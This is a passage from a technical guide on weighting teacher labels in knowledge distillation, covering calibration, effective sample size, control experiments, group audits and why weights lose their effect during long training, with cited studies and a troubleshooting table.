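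### Ranking and calibration

Weights can rank targets well without being calibrated. If the teacher is reliable on 50% of one group of targets and 10% of another, weights of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same AUC as the calibrated weights of 0.5 and 0.1, because both pairs put the groups in the same order. Weights can also be perfectly calibrated overall without distinguishing one target from another, as happens when every target's weight is the teacher's average reliability.

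Some uses need only the ranking of the weights to be correct, such as sending the most doubtful 5% of labels to an expert or using a gate to keep a fixed share of the targets. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 also needs the weights to be accurate around 0.5. Multiplying the loss by the weights requires correct ratios between them. Halving every weight doesn't change the student's best prediction, but squaring them does, even though it preserves the ranking. On the blurred photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.8, squared weights would teach the student to predict 0.84. Mixing the label with a replacement is the most demanding use because the replacement gets a weight of 1 − w, so the actual value of w matters.

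When the ranking is good but the values are inaccurate, isotonic regression on trusted examples can correct the values while preserving the order. Kontonis and colleagues did this with the teacher's margin.

The teacher's calibration also matters when its probabilities serve as targets. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, model each of the teacher's probabilities as the true probability plus random noise with variance ν. The noise keeps the student moving around the solution instead of settling there, but doesn't shift the solution itself. For a class with true probability p, the size of this effect is proportional to ν/p², compared with 1/p for single labels drawn from the true distribution. By this measure, the teacher's probabilities are the steadier target for a class only when ν is below p. For a class with a probability of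 0.01, the teacher's typical error (√ν) must be below 0.1, while the limit for common classes is much looser.

Morad and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with 12 teacher-student pairs, using Bayesian teachers, which average predictions over many plausible settings of their parameters. In the most striking case, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its student was 4.27 points more accurate. A conversion of the ordinary teacher that needs less compute made that teacher 0.58 points less accurate but still improved the student by 3.16 points. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its probabilities are to the student. However, the reported scores come from the best of six training settings per pair, and averaging also makes predictions less extreme, so better calibration may not explain the whole gain.

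The theory covers only noise that averages to zero. A consistently overconfident teacher shifts the target itself, so the student learns the overconfidence. A weight that depends only on the context can't correct this.

### How much data the weights leave

Unequal weights make the student depend more heavily on fewer targets. The *effective sample size* measures this as

(Σw)² / Σw².

With 500 weights of 1 and 500 of 0.1, the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, 550²/505, or about 599. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If all the observations are equally noisy, averaging these 1,000 with their weights is as precise as averaging 599 with equal weights. Reliability weights are meant for observations that are not equally noisy, so a drop from 1,000 to 599 may be acceptable. The figure is most useful as a warning.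 If it falls from 1,000 to 30, a few targets dominate training, and results will probably vary a lot between runs. Computing it separately for each class also helps, because the total can be high even when a rare class has almost no effective data.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, show that this cost can make the theoretically correct weights too extreme. They analyse a linear regression on two groups whose proportions differ between training and testing. Let p₁ be a group's share of the training data, p₂ its share of the test data, and a the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. With n examples, d input features and noise variance σ², the best share of the total weight for that group is

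(p₂ + ηp₁)/(1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1)/[n a² p₁(1 − p₁)].

Suppose the group makes up 10% of the training data and half of the test data, a and σ² are both 1, and there are 49 features. With 1,000 examples, the standard correction gives the group 50% of the weight and leaves an effective sample size of 360. The best share is 36%, which raises the effective sample size to 576. With 10,000 examples, the best share rises to 48%. The formula doesn't apply directly to reliability weights, but the same trade-off exists. A simple way to manage it is to mix each weight with the average weight and choose the proportions on trusted validation data.

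### Keeping the step size the same

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes the size of the training steps but not the effective sample size. In the example with 1,000 targets, the average weight is 0.55, so with plain gradient descent a learning rate of 0.01 behaves roughly like 0.0055. The weighted student may therefore do better just because it took smaller steps, or worse because it hadn't finished training.

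The remedy is to divide every weight by the average over the whole training set, which turns 1 and 0.1 into 1.82 and 0.18. Dividing by the average of each small batch is riskier, because a batch in which every target has a weight of 0.1 would then count as much as a batch of reliable ones. The optimiser Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying every weight by the same constant. But if the loss includes a penalty, such as one for moving the student away from its starting point, smaller weights still make that penalty relatively stronger.

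Weights that depend on the student's predictions need a running average, since they change during training. Plotting this average is also a useful way to check for drift. *PriFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, found that weights computed from the model in training drifted quickly, mostly at the beginning, and reinforced themselves. To test the effect of this drift, it trained fresh copies of the original model using weights from models frozen at different stages of fine-tuning. Weights from a model fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples gave substantially worse results. A practitioner who suspects this problem can train a second student with weights computed once, from the original model, and compare the two students.

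### Controls

A comparison with ordinary training can't show why a weighted student did better. Three further training runs help to separate the explanations:

- **Equal weights with the same total.** Every target gets 0.55. If this student matches the weighted one, the gain came from the step size.
- **The same weights, shuffled.** Each weight moves to a randomly chosen target. This preserves the average and the effective sample size but removes any connection with reliability. Shuffling only within each class also preserves the balance between classes, so it tests whether the weights do more than rebalance them.
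- **A gate that keeps the same share.** The student trains on the 55% of targets with the highest weights, all counted equally. If it does as well, the exact values of the weights add little to the ranking.

If the weights change during training, the control should reshuffle them at every step so that its average weight changes in the same way. In the experiments on language-model teachers, the random weights for specialist teachers and the version of the prompt gate that only skipped rejected prompts served similar purposes.

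The gate matters because selection alone can produce large gains. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, several selection methods beat training on the full dataset while using only 5% of it. The proposed method selects examples and then weights them, so it should be compared with other methods limited to the same 5%.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected whether a language model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then changed 2.5% of the training data. Across four models, doubling the weight of the chosen examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, and varying the weight produced no steady trend. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had strong effects, much larger than rewriting randomly chosen ones. The estimates had therefore found useful examples, even though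 changing their weights did little. Trying several strengths is also a good check on reliability weights, for instance by raising them to the powers 0, 0.5 and 1. A real effect should usually grow with the strength, at least at first.

Each control also needs several *training* seeds, which vary the student's initial parameters and the order of the data. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a 95% range of about ±1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each method narrows this to about ±0.6 points. Repeating only the evaluation, as in the tests of position weights, doesn't measure this variation.

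Using the same seed and data order for both methods makes the comparison more precise when these choices affect both results in similar ways. Repeated runs should also vary the seed of any model that computes the weights. Morad and colleagues varied the seeds of both teacher and student over five runs.

A fair comparison also requires tuning every method thoroughly. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) first tuned a competing loss over its published range of settings and got 58.6% accuracy. A more thorough search raised the accuracy by ten points and put the competing loss ahead of their own method. Similarly, useless weights can appear to help if the unweighted baseline has a poorly chosen learning rate.

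### Inputs with low weights

Suppose the unweighted student is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 70% of dark ones, while the weighted student gets 97% and 64%. If a fifth of the photographs are dark, overall accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.4% despite the six-point loss on dark photographs, so overall accuracy alone would not reveal that loss.

This check needs trusted labels, because the teacher's labels are least reliable on these inputs. Both students must be tested on the same low-weight group, so the practitioner should define it before training, using one fixed set of weights. If a student's accuracy is 70% on 100 dark test photographs, the 95% confidence interval is 9 percentage points either way, and it narrows to about 3 with 1,000 photographs.

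*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured how far average accuracy can mislead. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show a waterbird against a land background. The other two cover hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI). The table compares ordinary training with training that raises the weight of rare groups. Accuracy is in percent, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy.

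| Dataset | Average, unweighted | Average, weighted | Worst group, unweighted | Worst group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 63.7 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 66.4 | 64.8 |

On the two image datasets, weighting lowered average accuracy by about two points and raised worst-group accuracy by 24 and 36 points. Reliability weights can have the opposite effect if rare inputs look unreliable, because they shift training towards reliable inputs, as described earlier. The MultiNLI result shows that giving a neglected group more weight doesn't always help it.

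If the weighted student does worse on low-weight inputs, the audit helps explain why. If most of the targets for these inputs were reliable, the weights are wrong. If the weights are accurate, these inputs may have had too little influence on training. Restoring their share of the total weight, while keeping the differences among their individual weights, may then help. If nearly all their targets are bad, these inputs need new labels.

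### When weights lose their effect

Weights that pass every audit can still make no difference. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the classes in 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data with nine random starting points. Early in training, heavier weights on dogs led the network to label more images "dog". By the end, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled "dog".

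The final networks also agreed on individual images. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Taking a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting raises the first figure somewhat, but the weights still mattered little. The result held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, which is closer to the case of an unreliable teacher.

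The effect of a weight can fade during training because of the shape of cross-entropy. Once the student classifies a training example correctly and confidently, the loss on it is roughly e^(−m), where m is the log-odds the student gives to the label. A weight of 0.1 changes the loss to 0.1e^(−m), or about e^(−(m + 2.3)), which has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the log-odds. This change is large when m is 2 but negligible when m is 100, and a network that can fit every label keeps increasing m. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this process formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

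*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as long as each one settles at a value above zero. The proofs cover linear models and very wide networks that train for a very long time. The result does not cover a gate, because a gate's zero weights remove targets completely. It also may not cover a reliability posterior that approaches zero on a contradicted label. Byrd and Lipton found that removing training images from one class had a lasting effect on predictions, while weighting the loss did not. If a gate beats the corresponding weights after long training, the removal of targets may be the reason.

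Later work found three ways to preserve the effect. The first is regularisation strong enough to stop the student from fitting every label. Byrd and Lipton had already found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Sagawa and colleagues tested a method that continually raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. With standard settings on CelebA, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% both with and without the method. With a penalty 1,000 times stronger, accuracy in that group was 86.7% with the method and 37.8% without. Mild regularisation isn't enough, according to Zhai and colleagues' theory, because a student that still fits the training labels almost perfectly ends up close to the unweighted student. However, *Understand the Effect of Importance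 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication with three seeds, found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect only when the classes were balanced.

The second way is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network distinguished the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the weighted and unweighted versions end up identical, so the weights affect only the order and speed of learning. Early stopping can also help keep the student's probabilities calibrated, which matters because w depends on them. For logistic regression with more parameters than examples,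 *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that with a well-chosen stopping point, predictions become calibrated as the amount of data grows.

The third is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues use one that falls like 1/m for confident predictions. A weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as multiplying m by 10, so the weight still matters however large m becomes. In tests with ten training seeds, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points after the networks had fitted every training label. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Doing so may suit correcting class imbalance, but powers of a calibrated reliability weight are no longer calibrated. Because the weights keep their effect under this loss, any errors in them do too.

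In much of current practice, training stops well before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to stabilise, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four. On-policy distillation generates new text during training, so the student has less chance to memorise particular targets. The problem is most serious when a large student makes many passes over a fixed dataset. A direct test is to track how often the student reproduces low-weight training labels that the trusted sample shows to be wrong. If that rate approaches 100%, the weights are no longer protecting the student from those errors.

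### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than 80% of targets with a weight of 0.8 are reliable | The teacher is confidently wrong, or the student has learned its errors | Audit each group separately and recalibrate on trusted labels |
| The weighted student learns more slowly | A low average weight has reduced the step size | Divide the weights by their average, or train with equal weights of the same total |
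| Shuffled weights work just as well | The gain comes from the step size, class balance or chance | Shuffle within classes and add training seeds |
| A gate works just as well | The ranking is useful but the exact weights add little | Compare several thresholds and weight strengths |
| Results vary widely between training runs | A few targets carry most of the weight | Compute the effective sample size for each class |
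| Average accuracy rises but some groups get worse | Rare or difficult inputs have too little total weight | Test low-weight inputs with trusted labels |
| The weights drift towards 0 or 1 during training | The student is reinforcing its own beliefs | Compare with weights frozen at the start |
| The student keeps fluctuating late in training | The teacher's probabilities are noisy, or the step size is too large | Compare single labels with the teacher's probabilities, and lower the learning rate |
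| An early advantage disappears | The student has fitted even the low-weight labels | Track how many known wrong labels it reproduces, then try early stopping or a gate |
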